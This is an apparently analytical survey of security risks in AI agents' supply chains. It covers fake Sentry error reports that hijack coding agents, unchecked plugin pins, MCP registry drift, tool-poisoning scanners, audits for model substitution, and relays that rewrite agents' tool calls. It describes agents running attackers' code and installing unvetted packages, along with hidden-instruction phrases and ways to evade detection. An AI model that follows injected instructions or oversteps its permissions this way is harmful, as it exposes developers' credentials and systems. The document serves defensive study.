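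The packages in this demonstration did no harm, but the agents were working in real companies, so it is better evidence of ordinary behaviour than a laboratory test. It doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the files and installed nothing. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* recommends that companies clean up their documentation and that agents stop treating it as commands. A deployer can't do much about the documentation, but it can block packages that appeared on the registry only days ago. That would have stopped the agents from installing the researchers' packages as soon as they appeared.

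### Fake error reports

Sentry collects error reports from websites and apps. A site's code contains a key that visitors' browsers use to send errors to the site's Sentry account. Anyone who looks at the page's code can see the key, but Sentry considers this safe because the key can only submit reports, not read them. That design was reasonable when the readers were human developers, but coding agents can now fetch the errors through Sentry's MCP server and try to fix them.

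Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes a test in which researchers submitted false errors to Sentry that included a supposed fix. Agents such as Claude Code and Cursor took the text for Sentry's own advice and ran the researchers' code with the developer's permissions. Tenet calls this agentjacking. It found 2,388 organisations whose setup exposed them to it, and saw more than 100 agents act on the false errors. Hackread's *Agentjacking* instead reports more than 100 organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion. Tenet's own figure is the safer one to use, because several agents can belong to one organisation.

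Some coverage treated the research as an attack already under way. Tech Jack Solutions warned of active exploitation through 21 June, but it had verified the research from only one source, Tenet, which describes controlled tests. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the hijacking only as a possibility. Without a report from someone who investigated a real theft, the claim of exploitation remains unconfirmed.

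Agentjacking is a form of prompt injection, and checks on the tool itself would have missed it. The Sentry server was genuine, ran its proper code, and accurately passed on what it received, but anyone could write to the account behind it. Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026 and published six days later. By Tenet's account, Sentry responded by filtering the specific text used in the demonstration, so an attacker could get past the filter by rewording it. Tenet released a free tool to make Cursor and Claude Code more resistant. A stronger defense is to limit what the agent can do with bad advice. Trent recommends running coding agents in containers without long-lived credentials, so that there is little to steal if an agent is tricked into running an attacker's code.

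### A pin that nobody checked

Pinning protects the deployer only if the client checks that what arrives matches what it requested. Four popular coding agents skipped that check when they installed plugins, which are add-ons from public marketplaces. A marketplace would review a plugin and record the hash of the version it approved. The agent then requested that version from the plugin's repository and installed whatever came back. *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026 by AIR, the security company that found the flaw, shows that someone who controlled the repository could supply different code while the agent still reported the approved version.

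The four agents were Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could have replaced a harmless plugin on a user's machine without the user doing anything. According to Trent, AIR had working exploits in May and reported the vulnerability to the companies in June. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR disclosed the vulnerability publicly, and Google retired Gemini CLI and directed users to another product. The vulnerability therefore existed for at least a few weeks in all four agents, and probably for as long as each had offered pinned plugins.

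The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline were exposed to attack, and the exploits were AIR's own demonstrations. An attacker would first need control of a plugin's repository, but AIR's earlier work suggests that this is easier than it sounds. AIR had itself published a malicious skill and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. It also counted 925 skills whose repositories had been taken over, affecting 134,000 agents, though its brief account doesn't make clear who took them over.

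The missing check was a single comparison of two hashes, which the agent itself had to make. A marketplace could reduce the risk by accepting plugins only from certain code hosts, but AIR notes that this would not have helped with Gemini CLI. A company that had reviewed every plugin and pinned every version had no reason to suspect a problem. It could have found the problem by putting different code behind an approved version and checking whether the agent refused it.

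### A false report from a genuine news account

All of these cases involve malicious code or instructions that lead to it. The best-known example of false data alone is much older. At 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account falsely reported that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Hackers had taken over the account, and a group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility.

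Within about two minutes the Dow Jones index fell by roughly 1%, and the companies in the S&P 500 index briefly lost about $136 billion in market value. AP staff and the White House denied the report, and prices recovered within a few more minutes, too late for anyone who had sold near the bottom. Trading programs that scan headlines probably sped up the fall, but it is unclear how much of the selling they did.

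The message contained no instructions. It came from AP's real account over a properly secured connection, so checking the source's identity would not have caught it. Checking a second source would have, because neither AP's own newswire nor its competitors carried the story. But traders pay for fast news so that they don't have to wait for a second source. Someone who always waits five minutes avoids the loss on a day like this one but acts late whenever the news is true. The company with the €50,000 invoice is better placed, since its supplier can probably wait until somebody has phoned to confirm a new account number.

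### What a list of cases leaves out

One well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, and a good report also explains how. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases. The 1.7 million installs, the 2,388 exposed organisations and the 120 sites with unclaimed names measure opportunities for attack rather than victims, and no victim count exists for most of the real attacks.

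How people look for incidents also affects which ones they find. Koi and Zenity examine packages and skills that anyone can download, so they miss most of what happens on remote servers. FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware because the attackers had made a mistake. The real attacks on agents were also all thefts, and thieves have to send what they steal somewhere, which gives investigators a domain name or network connection to look for. A conversion tool that added half a percent to each total would not leave that kind of evidence.

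None of the discoveries described here began with someone noticing that an agent had drawn a wrong conclusion from false data. The only case of that kind is from 2013, and reporters at the White House could refute the false claim almost at once. Similar reports about today's agents may be scarce because such failures are rare, but a deployer that never checks its feeds against another source would have nothing to report even if they were common.

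## Censuses of tool registries: how often tools change

To measure how often tools change, researchers have to copy a whole registry, or a random sample of it, several times and compare the copies. Several studies did this for MCP servers in 2026. Their results range from under 1% of entries changing address in a month to more than half of all tools changing over a package's lifetime. The results differ mostly because the studies counted different things. None showed that the changes it counted were malicious.

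### Changes between published versions

Kraishan's August 2026 census of the official MCP registry covered 21,643 servers, with version records going back to September 2025. Only 8,900 had published more than one version. For those, he compared the description, packages and remote addresses listed in each version with those in the version before it.

Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed at least one field, and 40.6% had made at least one silent change. Kraishan calls a change silent if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or the destination changes. Most of the cases are less alarming than the term sounds, because any rewrite of a description counts, even a corrected typo. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had rewritten their description. The percentages leave out servers with a single version, which had no chance to change. Among all servers in the registry,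 21% changed something.

The 370 servers that kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host matter more. In the payments example, the conversion tool would look the same while the company's invoices went to a machine nobody had approved. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine migrations. But a takeover would leave the same record, and the protocol does not notify clients that have already installed the server of the change.

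At least half of the servers that changed did so within a day of first publication. Many users install a server long after its author has finished the first round of corrections, so Kraishan goes too far in concluding that a typical review is out of date the day it is made.

### A registry followed for 89 days

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured how long a review of a registry entry stays current. Bharti's software had been saving copies of the official registry up to six times a day. The 120 copies from 30 April to 28 July 2026 cover 19,099 servers, and the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 entries in that time. In each copy, Bharti hashed every server's whole entry and, separately, its description.

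Within 30 days, at least one field changed in 11.9% of entries, and the description changed in 3.3%. The 11.9% figure is fairly reliable, since three separate 30-day periods gave 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. After 89 days, 19.1% of entries had changed, but that estimate is based on much less data.

Compounding the daily rate of change overestimates how many servers change over 30 days. On a median day, 1.465% of entries changed. If each day's changes fell on a random set of servers, the share still unchanged after 30 days would be (1 − 0.01465)³⁰, or 64.2%, so 35.8% would have changed, which is three times the measured figure.

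Compounding the daily rate of change overestimates how many servers will have changed, because the same few servers keep changing. In a registry of 100 servers where the same two change every day and the other 98 never do, the daily rate is 2%. Compounding that rate predicts that 45% will have changed after 30 days, but the true figure is still 2%. The official registry is a milder case. Of the 18,748 servers that Bharti could observe for long enough, 75.2% never changed, while the most active 5% made 61% of all the changes. The error also grows with time. By day 89, compounding predicts 73%, against the measured 19.1%.

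New servers change most often. In one group that Bharti could track from arrival, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. A deployer that waits a couple of months before adopting a new tool will therefore have fewer changes to review.

The registry's description field holds at most 100 characters and is a blurb for people browsing the catalogue. The model reads separate tool descriptions. A vendor can change either without changing the other, so Bharti's 3.3% is not an estimate of how often tool descriptions change.

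### Tools that changed and servers that vanished

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the tools themselves. They collected 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers from npm and compared the tools in each server's first and latest versions. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The paper's introduction describes all of these tools as deleted or replaced, which overstates the result, because the most common changes on npm were new tools and reworded descriptions. The percentages also cover each package's whole history, an average of 18 versions. A deployer that pins one version gets none of these changes until it updates.

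Even a well-meant change can make an agent perform worse. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original tool accepted city names and returned every train between the two cities. An edited description mentioned that the agent could look up station codes first. The agent did so and then searched between only one pair of stations, and its score fell from 10 out of 10 to 5.

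Liu and colleagues had a language model make changes of this kind to 123 servers, then ran agents on 201 tasks. After five rounds of changes, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 7.15 to 6.77. Newer models have since replaced both. Scores were also lower on real past versions of 50 servers than on the current ones, though older versions tend to have fewer tools, which could explain part of the gap.

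Remote servers often disappear. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 of them from the hosting platform Smithery every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found much faster losses in July 2026, when 193 of 464 servers were gone three days after he first confirmed them. In Wang and colleagues' random sample from the official registry, the number of unreachable servers rose from 40 to 119 out of 1,000 in a month, and a single host accounted for 47 of the 119.

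Padilla's search method probably explains much of the difference. His discovery program, Petrel, combined eleven sources, including certificate records and scans of the whole internet, which pick up experiments that nobody meant to keep running. A server that has disappeared can't mislead an agent, but the deployer has to find and vet a replacement.

Names can also disappear from the registry and come back. Bharti counted 778 returns, 12 of them with a different description. The registry ties each name to a GitHub account or a web domain, so a stranger can't simply claim an abandoned name, but the hashes don't show whether the same person still controls the account.

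### Same version, different answers

Registry records can't show what a tool returns. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) installed 16 published MCP servers at exact versions and recorded how 59 of their tools responded to fixed inputs. They then repeated the calls eleven times over 77 days. They found that the responses of seven tools had changed, after allowing for timestamps, tools whose answers always vary, and three faults in their own measurements.

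Three of the seven tools report the weather, so their answers should change. A fourth recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. Its answers drifted further from the originals over time and by day 55 had reached the maximum difference the researchers could measure, although the server's version and two of its other tools had not changed. The researchers attribute the drift to the online service behind the tool.

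The remaining three servers changed when the researchers reinstalled them at the same versions. Their development kit accepts a wide range of versions of the library they use to check inputs. The reinstallation apparently fetched a different version, which worded its error messages differently. A lockfile covering every dependency would probably have prevented this.

Chen and colleagues found no sign of malice. The census is small and covers only free, read-only tools, with some preference for reputable publishers. Eighteen of the 59 tools answered every recorded call with an error, so the census would have missed any change in their actual function. A count of changed answers also can't distinguish faults from updated data, since a working exchange-rate feed would change its answers over 77 days.

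### Why the figures differ

| Study | What the researchers compared | Population | Time span | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Three registry fields | 8,900 servers with several versions | Up to 11 months | 51.1% |
| Bharti | Any registry field | All servers listed at the start | 30 days | 11.9% |
| Bharti | Registry description | All servers listed at the start | 30 days | 3.3% |
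| Wang and colleagues | Listed remote address | 1,000 random remote servers | One month | 0.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | Tools in the package | Original tools of 515 npm servers | First to latest version | 54.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Answers to fixed inputs | 59 tools at pinned versions | 77 days | 11.9% |

Most of the difference between Kraishan's and Bharti's figures disappears when the populations and periods are similar. Kraishan's 51.1% falls to 21% when single-version servers are included, and Bharti's figure for 89 days is 19.1%. The match is only rough because the two studies did not count exactly the same fields. The two 11.9% figures are a coincidence, since one is about catalogue entries and the other represents seven tools.

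A typical registry entry approved a month ago has about a one in eight chance of having changed in some way since, and about a one in thirty chance that its description has changed. Nobody has a comparable figure for the behaviour of remote tools. Chen and colleagues come closest, but they ran the servers on their own machine.

### Zero poisoned tools or 47

Kraishan's scanner found no tool poisoning in 14,353 servers, but Padilla's audit of 414 internet-facing servers lists 47 of them (11%) under tool poisoning. At Padilla's rate, Kraishan's scanner should have found about 1,600, so chance can't explain the difference.

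Kraishan searched for hidden instructions in the narrow sense of wording that tells the model to ignore earlier instructions, conceal its actions from the user or read credential files before starting. His scanner looked for this wording in tool descriptions extracted from source code, but it could extract descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. It had no descriptions to search in the others, so the figure of 14,353 servers overstates how much he searched.

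Padilla's category is much broader, combining four tests from his auditing program, Corvus. The first searches descriptions for 47 known attack phrases (a number unrelated to the 47 servers). The second checks whether an outsider can get a server to list a fake tool, which would show that the server is vulnerable but not that anyone has poisoned it. The third covers prompt templates. The fourth requests the list of tools twice and reports a problem if it has changed without notice, so a server that innocently adds a tool without announcing it could count as poisoned.

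Padilla gives one total for all four tests. Corvus gives a match based on wording alone a confidence score below 40 out of 100, and its standard report omits findings that score below 40. If the published table also omits those findings, hidden instructions of the kind Kraishan looked for may account for few or none of the 47 servers.

Neither Kraishan nor Padilla knows how precise his detector is for tool poisoning. Kraishan's found no tool poisoning, so he had no findings to check. He checked 42 findings by hand in each of his seven other categories, and the share that were real ranged from 93% for unpinned dependencies to 17% for command injection. Padilla has not yet measured the precision of any of his tests. He verified 68 vulnerabilities by hand across all categories, but none of the three he describes in detail is a poisoned tool description.

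An earlier study, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025), identified six suspicious tool descriptions in the registry mcp.so, four of which were demonstrations of the attack. One of the six includes an instruction for the model, after finishing its task, to call a tool that marks an email as handled. It is unclear from the wording alone whether this is an attempt to steer the agent or ordinary advice on using the product.

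Pattern matching also misses a lot. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner on the tool lists from 1,907 recorded sessions. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the tampered lists and 16.3% of the clean ones, so it did no better than guessing. The test was partly unfair, because some of the tampering changed only the server's code, not the list, and the researchers ran the scanner without its optional language model. But the scanner also missed malicious instructions that the attacker had merely paraphrased.

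Kraishan found no poisoned descriptions in 4,238 repositories, so obvious poisoning is rare in the official registry. Even if his patterns, too, caught only 16% of poisoned descriptions, the true share would be under about 0.6% with 95% confidence, far below 11%. This calculation assumes that attackers don't test their wording against public scanners first, and those who do could escape every time. It also doesn't cover live servers whose text differs from their published code, or servers like productivity-suite, which sent harmful instructions only after three calls. The amount of subtle poisoning is therefore unknown.

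Scanners of agent skills disagree just as badly. *After the Party* (2026) found that three scanners gave conflicting results on 23,702 of 61,990 listings in the catalogue of skills for the agent OpenClaw. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that 81.9% of 35,600 skills with at least one warning had a warning from only one of three scanners. The scanners examine different things. VirusTotal, which looks for malware in code, flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry judged malicious, while the scanner SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. SkillSpector raised warnings on 75.3% of the skills that the registry judged merely suspicious. Anyone who quotes a prevalence figure from a single scanner should therefore name the scanner.

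### Stars and recent updates

Users who can't inspect a server's code often go by its popularity, which GitHub shows as a number of stars. In Kraishan's census, stars had almost no correlation with security findings. Serious findings were most common in the second-least popular tenth of servers (18.6%) and least common in the most popular tenth (7.5%), with no steady trend in between. Popular servers do better than others of the same size and age, but they also tend to have more code, which gives the scanner more to flag. Stars are little help in judging most servers anyway, since the median server has one.

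Servers whose developers had updated the code in the past 180 days had about as many serious findings as the rest. Together, stars, size, age, maintenance, archiving and licence explained very little of the variation.

A history of silent changes was a stronger warning sign, with nearly three times the odds of a serious finding. Kraishan suggests that both reflect careless development. Most serious findings were servers open to the network without authentication, so these comparisons concern sloppy security and don't measure whether a vendor is honest or its data is accurate.

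### When to check again

Re-checking only the servers that have changed most often would miss most of the servers that change later. Bharti ranked servers by their past description changes and selected the top 5%. That group included only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed in the following weeks, and about 10% of all servers that changed, including those added later. A server whose description had already changed was 4.8 times as likely to change again, but only 5% of servers had any such history, and about half of the later changes came from servers added to the registry after the ranking.

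Bharti recommends storing each review with a hash of the exact text reviewed and repeating the review whenever the hash changes. In July 2026, that meant reviewing about 39 descriptions a day across the registry. Periodically reviewing the whole catalogue would cover new servers and anything else the hash check missed. For 19,000 servers, this would take about 2,700 reviews a day if done weekly, or 630 if done monthly. By late October, the registry had grown to 49,562 records. If the rate of change has held, hash changes would now trigger about 100 reviews a day, and reviewing the whole registry weekly would take about 7,100 a day.

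Censuses of whole registries are work for a registry or a security company, but a deployer with thirty tools can compare every definition with the approved copy each time it connects.

The comparison has to use fresh data. Bharti checked the 18,543 current verdicts of his own scanner and found that 747 applied to descriptions no longer in the registry. About half of these verdicts were already out of date when issued, because the scanner was reading an old copy. It no longer issues verdicts on copies more than 24 hours old.

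Kraishan proposes, among other changes, asking for the user's consent again when a server moves to another host. This would add little burden because such moves are rare. Only six of the 1,000 servers that Wang and colleagues followed listed a new address after a month, and at that rate a deployer with thirty remote tools would see about two requests a year. But Wang and colleagues point out that an operator can replace the software behind an unchanged address.

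That gap remains even if registries adopt all of these policies. The Amazon documentation tool ran from the same pinned package for 77 days while its answers changed completely. The researchers noticed only because they kept calling it and comparing the results.

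## Audits of hosted models and relays

A tool that looks up documentation should return much the same pages from one day to the next, so researchers can spot a change by repeating a call. Hosted language models are harder to check this way because their output is partly random. When the same question gets a different answer, an outsider has to work out whether the difference is due to chance or a real change. The vendor may have updated the model, or may be serving a cheaper one under the same name.

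### Lost ability or changed behaviour

In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

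Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, disagreed. Every number in the test was prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering "prime". When they tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". They argued that the model's default guess had changed rather than its ability. The June version also put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running, and the study had not checked whether the code inside was correct.

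Chen, Zaharia and Zou then repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and composites. The March version scored 84% and the June version 51%, about the same as guessing. They attributed part of the drop to the June version working through the steps less often when a prompt asked for them. The June version was a problem for a deployer whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically, whether or not the model had become less capable. Later methods mostly test for any change in a model's output and leave its ability to be assessed afterwards.

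### Comparing two sets of answers

In 2025 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed Model Equality Testing. The auditor sends the same prompts to the hosted model and to a trusted copy, collects several answers to each, and measures how far apart the two collections are. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares how alike two answers from the same source are with how alike two answers from different sources are:

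MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from one source, y and y′ are answers from the other, k measures how similar two answers are, and E means the average over all pairs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin measure similarity by counting the positions at which two answers match. If both sources have the same distribution of answers, MMD² differs from zero only by chance.

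Suppose the prompt is "Name a colour", and k is 1 when two answers are the same word and 0 when they differ. Each model is sampled ten times. The trusted copy returns blue eight times and red twice, while the hosted model returns each five times.

- Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
- Two answers from the hosted model match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.
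- One answer from each matches with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50.

MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. To judge whether 0.18 is large, the auditor shuffles all 20 answers, splits them into two groups of ten, recalculates MMD², and repeats this many times. About 35% of shuffles give at least 0.18, so the difference could easily be chance. With 40 answers from each source in the same proportions, only about 1% of shuffles do, which is good evidence that the sources differ.

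A vendor can make substitution much harder to detect by replacing only some of the answers. If a tenth of requests go to the substitute, the share of "blue" answers falls from 80% to 77%. MMD² shrinks with the square of the share replaced, so it is 0.0018 instead of the 0.18 seen when every answer is replaced. For an 80% chance of detecting the substitution, the auditor would need about 3,000 answers from each source instead of about 40.

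An auditor can check a hosted model by comparing its answers with those from the released weights. A typical test uses 25 prompts with ten answers to each, or 250 requests. Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a vendor serves a model) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven had a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had released. Some of those vendors may have been using different settings or running a quantized model, which stores its weights with fewer digits and is cheaper to run. The test can't distinguish either case from a vendor substituting another model.

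The test needs only text from the vendor. But a vendor could notice the same few prompts repeating and send those requests to the genuine model.

### Ranking each answer against the genuine model

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ask the hosted model each question only once. The questions can be ordinary user queries. The auditor must be able to run the claimed model, so the method works only for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

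For each prompt, the auditor generates many answers locally and scores all of them, along with the hosted answer. The score depends on how far down the claimed model's list of likely next tokens (words or parts of words) each chosen token stood. The hosted answer's position among the m local ones is

r = (local answers with a lower score + U × local answers with the same score) / m

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the vendor is serving the claimed model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A substitute tends to choose tokens that the claimed model considers unlikely, so its values bunch up near 1. A standard statistical test, the Cramér–von Mises test, then checks whether the values from all the prompts are spread evenly.

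Zhu and colleagues used this method to detect a quantized version of a small Google model more reliably than they could with MMD. A provider can still evade it by replacing only a small share of the answers.

### When the vendor replaces one answer in ten

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for partial substitution, in which a different model handles some of the requests. Honest vendors run the same model with different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random its choices are. These settings make all the answers slightly more or less likely under the claimed model, whereas a substitute that handles a few requests leaves a few very unlikely answers among normal ones.

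The test has four steps:

1. The auditor sends 200 different prompts and runs the claimed model locally to find how probable it considered each token in the answers.
2. For each answer, the auditor calculates z, the amount by which its tokens were more surprising than expected, in standard deviations.
3. The auditor finds the temperature at which the z scores add up to roughly zero. This cancels most of the effect of the vendor's settings.
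4. The auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would normally produce. The limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

One audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges, plus a few minutes on a GPU. With 10% of answers replaced, the test caught at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. Mei and colleagues set the limits for the rank test and MMD to tolerate the same range of honest settings, and on short answers those two tests caught none.

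The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. With short answers, it detected the substitution of Qwen3.6-27B for Qwen3.8-27B in 33% of cases. With long answers from the developer's own platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. A dishonest vendor could therefore reduce its risk of detection by substituting a close relative of the model it claims to serve.

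False alarms were rare on 26 live endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest. The highest rate was 6.9% per audit, which would give a deployer that audited monthly about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Most of the others were below 1%. But the researchers judged honesty from the vendors' documentation and a short test of the temperature setting, so a vendor that secretly replaced a few answers could be among the 26. The audits also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own instructions to every request, 79% of the time with short answers and 99% with long ones.

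### One token an hour

Some vendors return log-probabilities with the text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens, and they reveal much more than the one token it chose. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, because the vendor's machines process requests in varying batches. The researchers therefore take ten samples from before a possible change and ten from after, average each token's log-probabilities within each set, and calculate the mean difference between the two sets of averages. They then shuffle the samples between the sets to test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

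In tests on five small models, this method detected even a single step of fine-tuning, which is one small adjustment to the weights. It also detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas Model Equality Testing became reliable only when half had been removed. Sampling once an hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

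The main weakness is that the vendor has to supply the log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large relay, only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach did so. A dishonest vendor could also stop supplying them, make them up, or recognise a customer who sends "x" every hour.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 live endpoints from ten vendors for more than four months. They found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at six of the vendors. New hardware or serving software can cause such a change as easily as a new model.

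| Method | What the auditor needs | Requests | Smallest change detected | How a vendor could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text, and a trusted copy or earlier answers | About 250 | Removal of half the weights, in Chauvin and colleagues' tests | Send repeated prompts to the genuine model |
| Rank test | Text and the model's weights | One per prompt | A quantized version of the same model | Replace a small share of answers |
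| API-TAIL | Text and the model's weights | 200 | Replacement of 10% of answers, in most cases | Use a close relative of the model |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities from the vendor | Ten before and ten after | One step of fine-tuning | Withhold or invent the log-probabilities |

Log-probability tracking compares an endpoint with its own past, so the auditor doesn't need the model's weights. The method also works for closed models whose vendors return log-probabilities, as Chauvin and colleagues found for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's models. But if the endpoint was already serving a substitute when monitoring began, the comparison won't reveal it.

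### Drift under a single name

Substitution occurs when the vendor serves a different model from the one it names. Drift occurs when the vendor changes a model's weights, hidden instructions, safety filters or the software that runs it, but still considers it the same model. For example, an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days, without changing the model's name either time.

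*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that tests for telling two models apart often average out smaller variations within one model, so they can miss drift. A vendor could also adjust an updated model to match the old one on the questions auditors usually ask.

OpenAI used to send customers a code with its answers, called the system fingerprint, that was supposed to identify the set-up that produced them. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes by repeatedly sending the same request to six OpenAI model names. Even the most stable name, a dated version from May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the least stable returned 223. No code appeared in more than 18.8% of the answers from any one name.

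A deployer that treated every new code as a warning would therefore get warnings constantly. OpenAI has not explained exactly what changes a code, and some of the variation may come from harmless differences between machines, so the codes don't show how much the answers changed. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

### What vendors disclose

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall's *Silent Updates* scored the public documentation of nine model developers and seven companies that host other developers' models. All nine developers offer dated or otherwise versioned model names, and eight publish release notes. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in how an existing version behaves, and two publish a list showing which dated version each general name currently points to.

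The model behind a general name can change. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten documented releases over 19 months. A deployer can avoid such changes by requesting a dated version, if one exists, but still has to trust the vendor to run it. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in its safety report. Anthropic came closest, by naming the exact version it had evaluated.

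Hosting companies also introduce differences. Only Together AI disclosed how heavily it had quantized each model. Replicate labels each deployment with a hash of its content, which Abraham and Bucknall consider the strongest link between name and model in their sample. But Replicate itself reports the hash, and customers who see only the model's answers can't recompute it.

One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The scores measure what vendors publish, so a low score doesn't mean a vendor changes its models often.

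Contracts can also restrict audits. Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking its service. Abraham and Bucknall count five more developers as restricting benchmarking, because those developers' terms forbid using their services to build competing products. That reading seems strained for a deployer that only wants to check its own supplier, but a company planning regular audits should get permission written into its contract.

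### Relays that rewrote tool calls

A relay can swap the model too, and it can also edit the answer. If the answer is a tool call, the agent may then run a command that the model never wrote. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for such edits in 428 relays. They bought access to 28 from sellers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities.

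*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full paper, describes how the researchers tested the relays. They opened an account with each one, gave a coding agent tasks in a sealed environment, ran every tool call that came back and watched what happened. They counted a relay as malicious only if it had changed a tool call so that the call ran an attacker's command or installed an attacker's package.

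Nine relays, one paid and eight free, altered calls. Two of the free ones hid it. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other altered calls only when the agent was running without human approval on a software project written in Rust or Go. Other relays may have had triggers that the tests never set off, so nine is a minimum.

The researchers also planted credentials in the traffic. Keys to Amazon's cloud service were used after passing through 17 of the free relays. Another free relay handled the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, and somebody then emptied the wallet, taking less than $50. These results don't prove that the relays' operators stole the keys. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), another commentary on the paper, notes that a relay often forwards requests through other relays, any of which could have leaked the key.

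Two more experiments showed how common such chains are. The researchers leaked an OpenAI key in forums and chat groups that relay operators use, and strangers used it to process 100 million tokens. They also set up poorly secured relays as decoys. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, other people's relays began sending traffic through these decoys, including 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The traffic contained 99 credentials, and in 401 of the sessions the agent was running commands without asking for approval. The users had chosen only the first relay and could not see the others.

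The sample came from the part of the market where trouble is most likely and leaves out the private services that large companies use, so 9 in 428, or 2.1%, is not an estimate for relays in general. One of the 28 paid relays was malicious. Even if the researchers had picked those 28 at random, the sample is so small that the true share of malicious paid relays could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

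An agent has no built-in defense against an altered call. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, found that four popular coding agents acted on altered calls whenever the researchers added no safeguards. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes sealing relays inside protected hardware, explains that the agent can't tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. Signed responses would address this, but model providers don't yet offer them.

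### What twenty relays delivered

In *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 English-language relays that sell access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that it answered reliably and that at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked every question five times through the relay and through the official service.

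Seven of the ten cheap relays gave significantly different results from the official service for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. One cheap relay got 41% of the Claude questions right while the official service got all of them, but another was flagged for a gap of only 5.6 percentage points. The link between price and quality is only suggestive (p = 0.07), and the sample was not random.

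Passing the test was weak evidence that a relay sent every request to the advertised model. In simulations where a relay sent a quarter of its Astra requests to another model, the test always caught the substitution if the other model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker, but only 4% of the time if it was GPT-6 Luna.

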